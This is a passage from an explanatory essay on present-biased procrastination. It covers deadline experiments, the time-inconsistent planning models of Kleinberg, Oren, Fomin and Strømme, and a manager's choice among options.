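With a deadline, the manager loses the option if she doesn't use it in time. Suppose the director will withdraw the budget for B after four weeks. The naive manager puts B off for three weeks and does it in the fourth, because she would rather do it then than lose it. By waiting, she loses 32 of B's long-run value of 548. In the model, a short deadline is better than a long one, and a long one is better than none.

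In a 2002 experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, people proofread three texts. Those who had to hand in one text a week found more errors than those who set their own deadlines, who in turn found more than those with a single deadline at the end. Setting their own deadlines therefore helped people, but they didn't set them as well as the researchers did.

Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, summarise other studies in which people stood to gain personally. Shu and Gneezy found that people were more likely to use café and cinema vouchers that expired in two or three weeks than ones that lasted six weeks or two months. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to complete a long questionnaire. Sixty per cent returned it when they had five days, 42 per cent when they had three weeks, and 25 per cent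 when they had no deadline.

Knowles and colleagues' own experiment had a different result. They wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand, asking them to complete a five-minute online survey in return for a $10 donation to charity. One group had about a week to reply, another had about a month, and the third had no deadline. The response was lowest with the one-month deadline and highest with no deadline.

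Almost half of all replies arrived within the first three days, and only three people in the group without a deadline replied very late, so the open invitation didn't work by giving people more time to remember the survey. Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline makes people feel they can put the survey off, and some then forget it. People with no deadline may have assumed that they should reply soon, though this is a guess.

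Forgetting probably matters in other experiments. In one by Dmitry Taubinsky, 59 per cent of people completed a survey when they had two days to do it, compared with 42 per cent when they had 21 days. Reminders raised completion by 31 percentage points with the longer deadline but only 15 with the shorter one.

The studies of charitable tasks don't agree with each other either. Damgaard and Gravert asked previous donors to a Danish charity to give again, with their donation matched if they gave by a deadline. The length of the deadline made no difference, and people mostly gave promptly or not at all. Donating takes less time than completing a survey, so people may have had less reason to put it off.

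In *Deadlines and procrastination*, Knowles and Servátka advise allowing enough time for the task but not much more. That advice is hard to apply to option B. Most tasks in the experiments took a few minutes, and people lost little if they ignored them. A manager choosing B needs months to recruit and still has to read the AI's reports every Monday. The experiments support a short deadline for a first step, such as advertising the jobs, more clearly than a deadline for the whole of B.

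Carroll and colleagues prove that if sophisticated employees all have the same present bias, and the effort of acting is equally likely to take any value in a range, the best deadline is either immediate or infinitely far away. As the deadline moves later, procrastinators lose its protection faster than other people gain from being able to wait for an easier day. The proof relies on those assumptions, so it doesn't rule out moderate deadlines for people who are naive or who differ in their bias.

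A deadline also works only if the director will enforce it. If the manager has missed the date and the firm still needs its analysts, the director has a strong reason to extend it. Once the manager expects an extension, she can put B off as before.

### Removing options

Withdrawing the budget for B altogether would get option A done. It is less obvious what to remove from a project with many steps.

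In the network model from Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, a naive person chooses her route again after each step and gives up if every route seems to take more effort than the goal is worth.

Fomin and Strømme (2019), in a different paper also called *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe a student on a week-long course. Passing is worth 59 to him, and each day's effort feels three times as large on the day as it did in advance. If he works evenly, the five days require efforts of 6, 10, 10, 10 and 10. On the first day, the total effort seems to be 3 × 6 + 40 = 58, which is less than 59, so he starts.

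On the second day, the even plan seems to take an effort of 60. A slower plan, with efforts of 6, 10, 16 and 10 over the remaining days, seems to take only 54, so he switches to it. On the third day, he switches again, to a plan that leaves an effort of 21 for the last day. When that day comes, the effort feels like 63, and he drops the course.

If the instructor removes the third plan, perhaps by setting an earlier deadline for some of the work, the student passes. The slower plan then seems to take 56 on the third day, 58 on the fourth and 30 on the fifth, all less than 59.

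The instructor has to keep the even plan available, although the student never carries it out. Without it, the course would seem to take 60 on the first day, and the student wouldn't start. An option that people never use can therefore get them to start, whereas option B in the menu model stopped the manager from doing anything. If a director cut the most attractive route from a retraining programme because nobody ever finished it that way, managers might no longer start the programme.

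Kleinberg and Oren give an even stricter example, in which a person reaches the goal only if the designer removes nothing. They compare it to taking up the violin in the hope of becoming a concert soloist, finding the work too much, and still getting a lot out of playing. They point out that a designer who keeps such a route open may be deceiving people, though the mistake sometimes does them good.

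A designer may also want people to complete a particular step. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a supervisor who wants his doctoral student to do one especially interesting project. If he leaves her only the route that includes it, she gives up because the whole route looks too demanding. She does the project if he instead removes a single later task, because she starts on a route that looks easier and then switches to the one he wanted.

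### How hard is it to find the right one?

*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) proves that finding a set of deletions that gets the person to the goal is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The problem is easy if the designer is willing to leave only one route. Fomin and Strømme give a fast method for finding the best single route whenever one will work. But if the person may still have a choice at even one point, the problem is NP-complete, which implies the same difficulty. It becomes manageable again if there are few such points and the efforts are modest whole numbers, as they might be in practice. Belova and colleagues show that the problem is also hard when the designer wants people to complete just one particular step and wants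 to make few deletions.

These results concern large networks. If the manager has five options, there are only 32 possible menus, including the empty one, and her director could check them all in an afternoon. If he chooses badly, it is more likely to be because he doesn't know how much effort each option would take her, what benefits she expects or how present-biased she is.

### People differ, and conditions change

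A rule that helps one manager may hinder another, and it may stop suiting the first if she or her work changes. The director has to weigh the delay the rule prevents against the flexibility the manager loses, including the benefit of being able to wait for new information before deciding.

In *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) study a designer who sets penalty fees knowing only the range in which a person's present bias, β, lies. If β is fixed, not knowing its exact value makes the fees less efficient by a factor of at most 2. If β can change over time, the factor is at most 1 plus the ratio of the highest possible β to the lowest, which is 3 when β can vary between 0.5 and 1. These worst-case limits suggest that a designer can still choose useful incentives without knowing a person's exact bias.

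Dividing a task into smaller pieces can help many people without removing anything. Kleinberg and Oren consider a group whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a task whose total effort is half the reward for finishing it. If the task must be done in one go, half of the group finish it. With the best division into two pieces, in which the first takes about 41 per cent of the effort, 71 per cent finish. With four pieces, 84 per cent do. Nobody stops halfway, because anyone willing to do one piece is willing to do them all. However, people in this example can only carry on or quit, so it doesn't show whether smaller pieces would stop them from putting the next one off.

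A larger bonus doesn't always help, even for people who know themselves well. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes projects that a person who anticipates her own present bias would complete for one reward but refuse for a certain larger one. She refuses because she foresees that the larger reward would later make her willing to take a more demanding route.

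They also compare people who underestimate their bias with people who overestimate it, on projects that people must finish. Someone who underestimates it can do as badly as a completely naive person, whose total effort can grow exponentially with the size of the project. Someone who overestimates it never does nearly as badly. If she believes her β is 0.6 when it is really 0.7, she spends at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times the lowest possible effort. So a manager who isn't sure how much she procrastinates would be safer overestimating it.

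A director who can't measure β could be cautious in the same way when he sets dates for option B. With dates four weeks apart, even a completely naive manager acts if her β is at least 0.48, which is below every estimate from the experiments on effort. A manager who would have acted without the dates loses at most 32 by waiting for one, compared with the 548 the procrastinator would lose without them.
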